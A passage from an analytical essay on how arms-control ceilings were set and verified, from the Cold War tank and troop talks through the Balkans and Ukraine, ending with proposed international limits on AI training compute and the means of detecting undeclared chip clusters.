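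They suggest several ways to ease the conflict. A neutral body could inspect and report only whether a state was complying, though both sides would have to trust it to be impartial and to keep its findings from spies. Better satellites could reduce the need for visits. Daley warns that better analysis of monitoring data lets the other side infer more secrets from information a state has agreed to share.

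### Choosing a ceiling under doubt

Negotiators have to choose a ceiling without knowing r or h. They could use the best estimate of each. If the middle values in the table of hidden forces seem most likely, r is 1.5, h is 1,000 and the ceiling is 2,000. This method is simple, but it leaves no room for error. That ceiling protects the defender in only four of the nine combinations in the table.

Another way is to assume the worst about everything. With r at 1.2 and 3,000 hidden tanks, the safe ceiling is 15,000. If each side now has 10,000 tanks, this rules out any cut. Worst-case reasoning also favours whoever can imagine the most alarming form of cheating. In the test-ban debate, engineers knew that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion. Daley recounts that opponents of a ban could stress the assumptions that made this look easy, while supporters could stress how hard it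 would be to dig the cavity and keep it secret. In *Verification* (1985), a book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Allan Krass complained that both sides exaggerated. Some enthusiasts claimed that satellites could read licence plates, and some opponents invented bizarre schemes that could defeat any monitoring.

The alternative is to look for a ceiling that works under many assumptions, even if it is not the best under any of them. The next table shows the number of combinations in which each ceiling protects the defender.

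| Equal ceiling | Combinations in which the defence holds, out of nine |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4 |
| 3,000 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 7 |
| 6,000 | 8 |
| 15,000 | 9 |

A ceiling of 6,000 tanks lets both sides cut their forces by 40%, and it fails only when r is 1.2 and the rival hides 3,000 tanks. To guard against that case, inspectors would need to be able to rule out more than 1,200 hidden tanks, the most the defence can withstand at that ceiling when r is 1.2. Each side could also fortify its border, which should raise r.

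Some combinations may be much more likely than others, so these counts are not probabilities. They also depend on which values the analyst includes. If r could be as low as 1.1, a ceiling of 6,000 would fail against 1,000 hidden tanks. Analysts who disagree about the best estimate may also disagree about the range, and a government that dislikes the treaty can always ask for a wider range.

Negotiators can reduce the harm from a mistake by cutting in stages. They might go to 6,000 first and use the next few years of inspections to narrow the estimate of hidden stocks before deciding whether to go lower. They would learn much less from inspections about r, which depends on how well the two armies would fight.

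## How negotiated ceilings were actually chosen and checked

In November 1973, soon after the Vienna talks on mutual and balanced force reductions (MBFR) began, NATO proposed that each alliance keep no more than 700,000 ground troops in Central Europe, or 900,000 including air forces. The Warsaw Pact eventually accepted those numbers, but the talks failed, partly because the two sides could not agree on how many soldiers the Pact already had.

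### A gap of 175,000 soldiers

In 1976 the Pact gave figures for its own forces that were much lower than NATO's estimates. The table follows Bowman (1985), *Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe*. The last column shows how many soldiers the Pact would have had to remove to reach the ceiling.

| Pact forces in Central Europe | Ground | Air | Total | Cut needed to reach 900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
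| NATO's estimate | 962,000 | 200,000 | 1,162,000 | 262,000 |
| Pact's figure | 805,000 | 182,300 | 987,300 | 87,300 |
| Gap | 157,000 | 17,700 | 174,700 | 174,700 |

About 80,000 of the disputed soldiers were Polish troops whom the Pact did not regard as combat forces. Smaller differences over East German and Czechoslovak troops could have come from definitions or ordinary intelligence errors. But the East had not accounted for about 50,000 Soviet soldiers, the equivalent of more than four divisions. The two sides never resolved the gap, which the Federation of American Scientists' *CFE Chronology* puts at 183,000.

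If the Pact had removed only the 87,300 soldiers that its own figures required, NATO would have believed that the Pact was still 19% above the ceiling. The disputed soldiers might not have been decisive in a war. By the earlier formula for hidden forces, a defence under a ceiling of 900,000 could survive 180,000 undeclared soldiers if r is 1.2 and 450,000 if r is 1.5. Even at the cautious value of 1.2, the whole gap would have been just tolerable, as far as soldiers are a fair measure of strength. NATO still had reason to insist on agreed data, because it could not confirm a cut without knowing the starting figure, and a Pact that had understated its forces once might do so again.

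NATO gradually gave way. In 1984 it offered to postpone agreement on the Pact's numbers until after the first withdrawals, if the Pact accepted Western terms for inspection. In December 1985 it dropped the demand for agreed numbers before a first cut, but asked for 30 inspections a year, up from 18. The first withdrawals it proposed also shrank.

| Year of NATO's proposal | Soviet troops to leave | US troops to leave | Ratio |
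|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 68,000 | 29,000 | 2.3 |
| 1979 | 30,000 | 13,000 | 2.3 |
| 1985 | 11,500 | 5,000 | 2.3 |

The ratio stayed the same while the Soviet cut shrank by five-sixths. A search for terms that Moscow would accept can explain this pattern, while changes in the military balance hardly can.

NATO's 1973 proposal had a clear military purpose. It called for 68,000 Soviet soldiers to leave as a complete tank army, with 1,700 tanks. Two such armies stood in East Germany opposite weak sectors of NATO's line, within easy reach of the Ruhr and the Channel ports. By the end of 1979 NATO had dropped the tanks from its demands because it had no weapons left that it was willing to trade for them.

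Bowman, a US Air Force officer, thought a treaty on these terms would make NATO less secure, because the Pact's advantage came mainly from its weapons and NATO needed more soldiers to keep its units ready. Leonard Sullivan and colleagues made a similar objection to counting soldiers in a paper for *NATO-Warsaw Pact Conventional Force Balance* (1988), a collection from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. They thought surviving equipment was more likely than the number of men to decide a battle.

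### Where the CFE ceilings came from

The negotiators of the CFE Treaty counted weapons instead. Mikhail Gorbachev had made this easier in 1986 and 1987 by conceding that the side with more forces should make the larger cuts, according to a history of the US On-Site Inspection Agency published by FAS. The January 1989 mandate for the talks was to eliminate the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action, which resembled the aim of a combat model. The table shows what each alliance proposed in 1989, the ceilings in the November 1990 treaty, and what each alliance declared when it signed.

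| Weapons per alliance | NATO's proposal | Pact's proposal | Treaty ceiling | NATO's holdings | Pact's holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 25,091 | 33,191 |
| Artillery pieces | 16,500 | 24,000 | 20,000 | 20,620 | 26,953 |
| Armoured vehicles | 28,000 | 28,000 | 30,000 | 34,453 | 42,949 |
| Combat aircraft | 5,700 | 1,500 (strike aircraft only) | 6,800 | 5,939 | 8,372 |
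| Attack helicopters | 1,900 | 1,700 | 2,000 | 1,736 | 1,701 |

Both alliances based their proposals on what the weaker side already had. In March 1989 the Pact offered ceilings 10% to 15% below the lower of the two sides' holdings, and in May President George H. W. Bush proposed to cap aircraft and helicopters at 15% below NATO's level. Neither rule takes account of how many weapons a defence needs. The final artillery ceiling was close to the midpoint between the two proposals. The final ceilings on armoured vehicles and helicopters were above both proposals, and neither alliance had to scrap any helicopters.

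Aircraft limits were the hardest to agree on. FAS's *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*, a chapter of the same history, recounts that the Pact had over 2,000 more land-based combat planes than NATO and that Moscow wanted the treaty to preserve this lead. In early October 1990, the American and Soviet foreign ministers, James Baker and Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed that no country could have more than 5,150 planes, a limit that reflected the Soviet High Command's minimum needs. The ceiling of 6,800 per alliance followed on 15 October. A single country could hold about a third of all the tanks the treaty allowed in Europe but 38% of the aircraft, apparently because the negotiators had chosen the number of aircraft first. A separate political declaration let the Soviet Union keep another 400 land-based naval planes.

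Neither FAS account traces any of these ceilings to a simulation, though analysts did study the issues under negotiation. Kelley's RAND study, for example, found that NATO could concede a good deal on aircraft if it got its cuts in tanks and artillery. NATO did accept a ceiling 1,100 planes above its own proposal. That is consistent with the study's advice, but Moscow's refusal to accept fewer planes could explain it equally well.

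The treaty's limits on where weapons could be are closer to the logic of a combat model. In a central zone around Germany, each alliance could keep 7,500 tanks, which is within Davis's range of 6,600 to 8,100 for the smallest force able to hold the front. The match may be a coincidence, since Davis's figure was for an army at war and the treaty's was for peacetime, when NATO could still bring in more tanks from other zones. *CFE and Military Stability in Europe* (Peters, 1997) credits the zones with preventing either alliance from massing its forces for a surprise attack. But the Pact dissolved its military structure in April 1991, before the treaty took effect, so nobody tested the zones against the threat they addressed.

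American negotiators thought that counting soldiers could become impossible, because armies were reorganising and the parties disagreed about reservists and naval infantry. A separate agreement in 1992 let each country set its own ceiling, and the ceilings were high. Russia's ceiling, for example, was 1,450,000, but by late 1995 Russia had about 818,000 soldiers in the area.

### Weapons beyond the Urals

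Delegates exchanged their data on 18 November 1990, the day before the signing. American officials thought the Soviet figures were 20,000 to 40,000 weapons too low. Soviet diplomats replied that the army had destroyed or exported some of the missing weapons and moved others east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. FAS's chronology puts the number moved at 57,300, far more than the 34,700 or so that the treaty required all the Pact countries together to give up.

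A Soviet general had described many of the transfers at a Pentagon press conference in October, and Shevardnadze had sent Baker a list, so these weapons were not strictly a hidden stock. But units that had given up their weapons no longer counted as inspection sites, so the number of Soviet sites that inspectors could visit fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000, according to the agency's history at FAS. The Soviet army had also reassigned three divisions to the navy and argued that the treaty did not cover them.

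About 8,000 tanks had gone to units in Asia or to storage beyond the Urals. If all of them had come back, the eastern side would have had 28,000 tanks against NATO's 20,000, a ratio of 1.4. The defence could have withstood that ratio if r was 1.5, but not if r was 1.2. NATO would probably have had some warning, because the tanks had a long way to travel.

In June 1991 Moscow agreed to count the reassigned units and to destroy at least 14,500 of the weapons beyond the Urals by the end of 1995. Russia missed the deadline. The parties gave it until 2000 and relaxed the rules so that Russia could leave weapons outdoors to decay and inspectors would examine a sample.

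By May 1996 the parties had eliminated more than 58,000 weapons under the treaty and carried out over 2,500 inspections. *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty* (Rosa Hernández, 2023) gives a later total of more than 72,000 weapons. According to figures published by FAS, American inspectors led 274 inspections between July 1992 and March 1996. They observed the destruction of weapons in 142 of these, visited declared sites in 116, and carried out only 16 challenge inspections, which allowed a team to look elsewhere. The inspections therefore provided much better evidence about declared weapons than about undeclared ones.

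Countries would have removed many of the weapons even without a treaty. American holdings in Europe fell by 63% between 1992 and 1995, mainly because of the Gulf War and cuts to the US armed forces after the Cold War. In January 1999 NATO and its three new eastern members together held 72% of the weapons they were allowed, according to the Arms Control Association (2000). The ceilings were not limiting NATO's forces at that time, though they could still have mattered if a country had begun to rearm.

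### How the treaty ended

The treaty set equal ceilings for two groups of countries, and one of the groups soon dissolved. When Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, their weapons still counted toward the old eastern ceiling. The treaty also had no procedure for adding countries, so the Baltic states later joined NATO with no treaty limits on their weapons.

Russia objected most to the ceilings on its northern and southern flanks, which it exceeded during its wars in Chechnya. In 1996 the parties kept the flank ceilings but removed several Russian districts from the flank zone. An adapted treaty of 1999 would have replaced the two alliances' ceilings with national ones. NATO countries refused to ratify it while Russian troops remained in Moldova and Georgia, and it never took effect.

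Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty in 2007 and withdrew on 7 November 2023. The White House (2023) announced the same day that the United States would suspend its obligations from 7 December, and the other NATO members in the treaty did the same. The State Department's reason was that the allies should not be bound by a treaty that did not bind Russia (quoted in Giveh and Kimball, 2023, *NATO Allies Suspend Participation in CFE Treaty*).

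The 29 other parties kept implementing the treaty for more than 15 years after Russia stopped. Alexander Graef, a researcher in Hamburg whom Rosa Hernández quotes, thought its remaining value lay in information exchange and inspections, not in its numerical limits.

### Unequal limits in the Balkans

The Dayton accords, which ended the war in Bosnia in 1995, required the former enemies to negotiate limits on the same five kinds of weapon. Annex 1-B also set limits that would apply if the talks failed. Yugoslavia (by then only Serbia and Montenegro), Croatia and Bosnia would be allowed weapons in the ratio 5 to 2 to 2, roughly in line with their populations. Within Bosnia, the Bosniak-Croat Federation would be allowed twice as many as the Serb republic, Republika Srpska.

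The parties signed an agreement on these lines in June 1996. It gave them 16 months to make the reductions and provided for yearly data exchanges and inspections. It allowed 1,025 tanks for Yugoslavia, 410 for Croatia, 273 for the Federation and 137 for Republika Srpska. The next table compares the tanks on each side in several possible wars.

| Attacker | Defender | Ratio of tanks |
|---|---|---|
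| Yugoslavia | Croatia | 2.5 |
| Federation | Republika Srpska | 2.0 |
| Yugoslavia and Republika Srpska | Croatia and Federation | 1.7 |
| Yugoslavia and Republika Srpska | Federation | 4.3 |
| Croatia and Federation | Republika Srpska | 5.0 |

Most estimates of r for Central Europe lay between 1.2 and 2.0. Even the highest estimate, applied to the Balkans, would make several of these wars look winnable for the attacker. The limits therefore left each party dependent for its safety on its allies and on the NATO-led peacekeepers who were in Bosnia from the end of 1995. A population ratio has little to do with whether a defence would hold, but the parties could calculate it from a census without agreeing on how well anyone's army fought. Peters thought the limits contributed directly to whatever stability the region had.

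### Three inspections or seven

Governments have bargained over the number of inspections in much the same way. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three a year for a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that no technical expert had produced either number. Scientists could still work out what each quota would achieve. With the detection chances from the earlier example, 27% for three inspections and 53% for seven, three inspections would deter secret testing only if the penalty for being caught was at least 2.7 times the gain, while seven would need a penalty of about 0.9 times the gain.

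But seismologists could not say how much a secret test was worth to Moscow, or how Washington would punish one. Each visit was also a chance to spy, so the Soviet Union had a reason to want fewer visits no matter how good the instruments were.

Technical work had more influence later. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect explosions, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty adopted many of its ideas. Daley, drawing on a history by Nancy Gallagher, argues that such evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions, and that politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

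### Proposed caps on Ukraine's army

The peace talks over Ukraine have produced several proposed limits on the size of Ukraine's armed forces, none with a matching limit on Russia's. The table shows each limit divided by the length of the front, about 970 kilometres. The figures cover the whole force, including pilots, sailors and trainees.

| Proposal | Troops | Troops per kilometre of front |
|---|---|---|
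| Russia, Istanbul talks, 2022 | 85,000 | 88 |
| Ukraine, Istanbul talks, 2022 | 250,000 | 260 |
| US 28-point plan, November 2025 | 600,000 | 620 |
| Revised plan, December 2025 | 800,000 | 830 |

The American plan did not limit Ukraine's weapons, according to CSIS's *The Unfinished Plan for Peace in Ukraine*. The figure of 800,000 came from a European counter-proposal, the Kyiv Independent reported. European governments endorsed that figure in Berlin in December 2025, in a statement that also proposed a US-led mission to monitor a ceasefire (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025).

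Volodymyr Zelensky justified accepting a limit of 800,000 personnel by saying that it reflected the army's real size and that his commanders had agreed to it, according to Ukrinform's *Size of AFU under possible agreement can be 800,000 personnel*. Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief, told an interviewer that 800,000 would be enough to repel a new Russian attack and that the plan did not restrict mobilisation, according to RBC-Ukraine. Neither cited a model or a calculation.

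Ben Hodges, a former commander of the US Army in Europe, disagreed with Syrskyi. In an interview carried by Defense News (2025), he argued that the cap would leave too few soldiers to rotate units, train replacements and expand the army quickly if the ceasefire failed.

As in Vienna, the sources disagree about the starting figure. Zelensky put Ukraine's army at 800,000 and CSIS put it at roughly 880,000, while Defense News described the cap as a 20% cut, which implies a million. The 800,000 cap is therefore no cut, a cut of about 9% or a cut of 20%, depending on the source. Inspectors would also have to decide which reservists to count, and if Ukraine could mobilise freely, the cap would be a poor guide to the size of the army it could field in a war.

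By late 2026, Kyiv treated 800,000 troops as the force it wanted to keep rather than a limit it had accepted. In October, Zelensky called the army's size an internal matter that Ukraine would not discuss with Russia or the United States, though he said the army might be smaller if Ukraine joined NATO (UA.News, *Zelenskyy Outlined What the Army Should Look Like After the War*). During talks with American and Russian officials in Abu Dhabi in November, Ukraine asked its Western backers to pay for 800,000 troops for ten years (DeCamp 2026, *Ukraine Wants Western Funding for 800,000-Strong Military for 10 Years After War*). The parties had not agreed on any cap.

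### Bargains and models

Most of this record supports the view that limits are political bargains, which models at best justify afterwards. The clearest example is NATO's planning in 1970, when planners kept a 2 to 1 balance from one draft to the next but changed their reason for thinking it safe. New START is similar, since American officials said a range of forces would have met their requirements.

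The other view is that analysis ruled out dangerous options before the bargaining began. NATO refused equal percentage cuts throughout the MBFR talks, and the CIA had warned in 1970 that large symmetrical cuts would be risky. The CFE ceilings also stayed well above the level at which NATO's defence collapsed in RAND's simulations. But this is weak evidence that models influenced the outcome, because NATO had other reasons to make the same choices. It had fewer tanks than the Warsaw Pact, so it would have preferred parity anyway, and few defence ministries want to scrap most of their own weapons.

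The evidence would be stronger if a government had given up something it wanted because of a model's results. The aircraft ceiling comes closest of the cases here, but the Soviet refusal is enough to explain that outcome.

In their paper for GAO, Sullivan and colleagues thought analysts should compare proposals and identify the forces that make an invasion possible. They did not expect models to produce the limits, and called the search for a single analytical answer about a regional balance inappropriate. A rough calculation can sometimes rule out a proposal. With 85,000 troops, for example, Ukraine would have had fewer than 90 per kilometre of front, even if everyone, including pilots and cooks, had been at the front. But it cannot show whether 600,000 would be enough or whether Ukraine needs 800,000, because that depends on drones, reserves and how quickly its allies would help.

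## Proposed limits on AI computing power and what inspectors could detect

The CFE negotiators limited weapons that inspectors could count and left out the skill of the people using them. Most authors who propose limits on AI would similarly restrict computing power, or compute, instead of the abilities of AI systems. The main reason, given in the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), is that nobody can build the most advanced systems without a great deal of compute.

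Only a few companies can make the specialised chips that supply this compute. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, produces almost all of the most advanced chips. Three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, costs about $40,000, and consumer hardware is a poor substitute because hundreds of smaller chips joined together are far less useful than their raw speed suggests. Daley, who wrote a history of the test-ban talks with AI in mind, adds that a large training run leaves evidence before the model is finished, so a rival may still have time to respond.

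### Capping a training run, a stock or its growth

Analysts measure the compute used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP). This compute equals the number of chips times the useful operations each chip performs per second times the length of the training run in seconds.

A cap on training runs restricts what developers do with their chips, so inspectors have to know how the chips are used. With a cap on the stock of chips, inspectors only have to count them, but the cap also restricts harmless uses, and an owner can still reach any total amount of computation by running a small cluster for longer. A cap on growth lets both sides keep the chips they have but limits how fast they add more. If both stocks grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same, as it does under equal percentage cuts.

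The United States briefly adopted a cap of the last kind for other countries, without negotiating it with them. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes the export rule, later withdrawn, which would have let each country in a large middle group, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027.

### A ban above 10^24 operations

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that would cap AI training. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers knew how to do so safely. Scher and colleagues think this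 could take decades.

| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site | Banned |

The last rule supports the others. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, an unregistered cluster of 16 chips needs about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24.

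Scher and colleagues chose these numbers by judgement, not from a model of stability. They say nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and that a limit set too high could do enormous harm, so they prefer a cautious one. They also compared the limit with existing models. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would stop developers from repeating those training runs. The parties could change the thresholds during negotiations or afterwards.

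Other proposals set very different limits. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues sets a ban at 10^25 FLOP, while *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both set it at 10^27, a hundred times as high.

Miotti and Aguirre would also cap the speed of a cluster, at 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, a cluster at the first limit would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and one at the second would need nearly four months. A speed cap therefore guarantees a minimum time to respond, provided nobody joins several clusters together.

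Scher and colleagues would let existing chips keep running existing models. They acknowledge that a country could then break out quickly by using those chips for forbidden training. If the parties instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a breakout might take a decade or more. They accept the risk of a quicker breakout to preserve the benefits of current AI.

### Plan A and the chips that stay hidden

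In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the deal, in which the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move them to data centres that each side can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres owned by big companies.

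The paper then models what a government could do with the chips it kept back. It estimates the chips and power available to an imagined secret Chinese project, and how fast the project's research would advance. It calculates that the project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This comes much closer to a model of stability than the reasoning behind the 10^24 FLOP limit, because it tests whether a violation would matter before the other side could respond. But the model starts from an assumed hidden stock of chips, and does not work back to the number each side may hold.

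The result depends on how strongly compute limits the pace of AI research. Kokotajlo argues that anyone who thinks a small secret project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect open projects, with far more compute, to get there in months. That would make the existing race even more dangerous, which is a good reason to want an agreement, but it does not show that the agreement would survive such a fast secret project.

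Plan A also limits how fast companies may add compute, with governments auctioning the permits, according to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* reports that the world's stock of compute in the scenario grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by roughly 25% to 100% a year until 2040. The plan is designed to improve AI through more hardware instead of better algorithms, partly because people can more easily follow the reasoning of large models built with familiar methods.

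Forethought, a research organisation, objects that this makes a breakout more dangerous every year. Total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make a runaway advance in AI software about five times faster. By that estimate, an advance that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Forethought leans towards capping hardware first and letting software improve slowly, because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy them.

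This objection conflicts with the earlier result that a higher ceiling makes a hidden force less dangerous. A higher ceiling also makes a secret cluster of chips less dangerous, but it leaves a government that openly abandons the deal with more computing power. Plan A responds by letting each side disable the other's new data centres. The chips would need a regular code from the rival country, or the data centres would be built abroad, where the rival could seize them. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, since it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedures for making decisions.

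### How small a site inspectors could find

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into three parts: keeping monitored chips from forbidden uses, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding undeclared chips. They think the first two remain feasible even under strict limits, because monitored chips are in known places and new ones come from a few factories. As a last resort, governments could switch off a site or halt production. The third part gets much harder as sites get smaller.

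A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. Joshua Clymer built a program that searches satellite images for data centres. It detected every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Smaller sites look like ordinary commercial buildings from outside, and their power use does not stand out.

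Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. If someone is, inspectors cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide. The 10,000 figure is based on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

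If each chip again performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 hidden chips together perform 4 × 10^18 and reach 10^24 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about three days. The table extends the calculation.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 290 days |

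As with tanks, a stricter limit on AI training needs better inspection. Under the draft treaty's ban, a site that inspectors might well miss could finish a forbidden training run before anyone had time to respond. A limit of 10^27 would give inspectors years to find the same site, but it would also permit runs a thousand times larger than the ban allows.

Investigators can also use sales records to find chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million, or 5%, untraced. To reach Plan A's figure of 1.5%, governments would have to reduce that number to about 300,000.

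Smuggling shows how many chips can escape existing controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export rules. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's compute. Under a treaty, the Chinese government could order the owners to declare these chips, or it could cheat by keeping them hidden.

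### Six layers of verification

Inspectors who found every chip would still have to determine what the chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared uses from ruling out undeclared ones. It proposes six largely independent sources of evidence, or "layers".

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their activity for confidential checks | Technical problems remain, and suppliers may be untrustworthy |
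| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power use and other measurements show whether the declared work accounts for all the activity | Checking the work requires separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Some people can lie without being caught |
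| National intelligence | Each government gathers its own evidence | Other parties may be unable to check it |

Baker and colleagues think that any one of these layers could eventually verify compliance, and that using several would guard against the failure of one. If three layers each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 88%. In the earlier inspection game, that would be enough to deter a violation worth up to seven times the penalty. But a government could weaken several layers at once by keeping its secret project small and isolated, so the real chance might be much lower.

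Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people could start sooner, but their effects are uncertain. Simpler checks could start immediately. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors count the chips in data centres and install cameras to make sure none leave. Cost may not be a major obstacle, since Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that Plan A's verification hardware would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

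Baker and colleagues studied the use of thousands of chips for several months. At the speed assumed above, 2,000 chips running for two months perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the draft treaty's limit. The treaty would therefore require inspectors to detect smaller runs than these six layers were designed for.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better monitoring can make an agreement less likely. His example is a deal in which the United States and China declare every training run above some amount of compute. To check these declarations, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily the owner uses them. They could also learn which sites do military work and how quickly the country could mobilise its compute in a crisis.

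Reporting only total computing use would expose less about a laboratory's work, but a series of totals might still reveal the timing of its experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images, hiring records and data on power use. AI makes this kind of inference easier, and a government must also consider what future systems could extract from stored data.

Daley describes a cycle in which fear of spying leads a government to share less, leaving more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the deal use that doubt to demand closer inspection, and the demand increases the fear of spying. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between verifying compliance and protecting security in older arms agreements, but Daley thinks AI could speed up the cycle.

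One reply is that engineers can separate evidence of compliance from other secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. An auditor could later demand the data behind a fingerprint, and a facility designed to protect privacy would check it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could report how much compute a developer had used without giving outsiders the model. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects such research to lower the cost of verification and reduce security concerns, and so improve the prospects for agreement.

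A second reply is to depend less on the other side's cooperation. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants intelligence agencies to develop their own means of monitoring compute. It also recommends building a fully verifiable data centre so that engineers can test the methods before any treaty depends on them. Plan A takes a third approach, making AI research public so that inspectors have fewer secrets to steal. Forethought worries that this would help China catch up. Making research public also would not protect military secrets.

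These replies weaken Daley's argument without refuting it. Most of the devices are still designs, and Daley notes that researchers have measured and reduced leaks only in a few limited tasks, not against a hostile state. Sharing very little also has a drawback, as *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that checking only totals, such as the FLOP used in training, would not be enough. Daley himself wants the two countries to test monitoring systems together before their negotiating positions harden, and to measure both what each system detects and what it reveals.

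He also points out that monitoring cannot create a shared interest in restraint. If a government expects a lead in AI to become permanent, it has little reason to give its rival any warning, no matter how well inspectors protect its secrets.

### Better algorithms under a fixed limit

A limit on compute becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with the same amount. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to the draft treaty's limit and to a cluster of 10,000 chips.

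| Years after the limit begins | Compute needed at the start to match a run of 10^24 FLOP | Chips needed to match 10,000 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3,300 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 8 × 10^25 | 120 |

At this rate, a permitted run could match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. Within two years, a cluster large enough for satellites to find would shrink to one they would probably miss.

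Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of average progress. Future progress may be faster than the historical average. Kokotajlo expects research to speed up once AI systems can do it themselves. At a tenfold improvement each year, the work of the 10,000-chip cluster would need only 1,000 chips after one year instead of two.

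Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as training. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable systems, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers. Plan A calls for slowing algorithmic progress but publishing what researchers find. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that somebody might publish a method efficient enough to make modest hardware dangerous, after which limits on large data centres would no longer help.

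### The steps of calibration applied to compute

Analysts of Central Europe began by choosing a war to model. For compute, the first step is to choose which event to prevent, and the proposals differ on this. Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they think would endanger everybody no matter who built it. That goal calls for an absolute limit. If the danger is that one country gains a decisive lead over the other, the ratio of their computing power matters more. If the danger is that a country openly breaks out of the agreement, the declared stock may need a cap too.

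The H100-equivalent is a fairly good counterpart to the second step, a common scale. Engineers can measure a chip's speed far more reliably than officers can judge how many tanks an artillery piece is worth. But the right weights still depend on the task. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. Those chips count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models, so for that purpose they could count as 1.5 million or more. The American import cap of 2025 did not count H20s.

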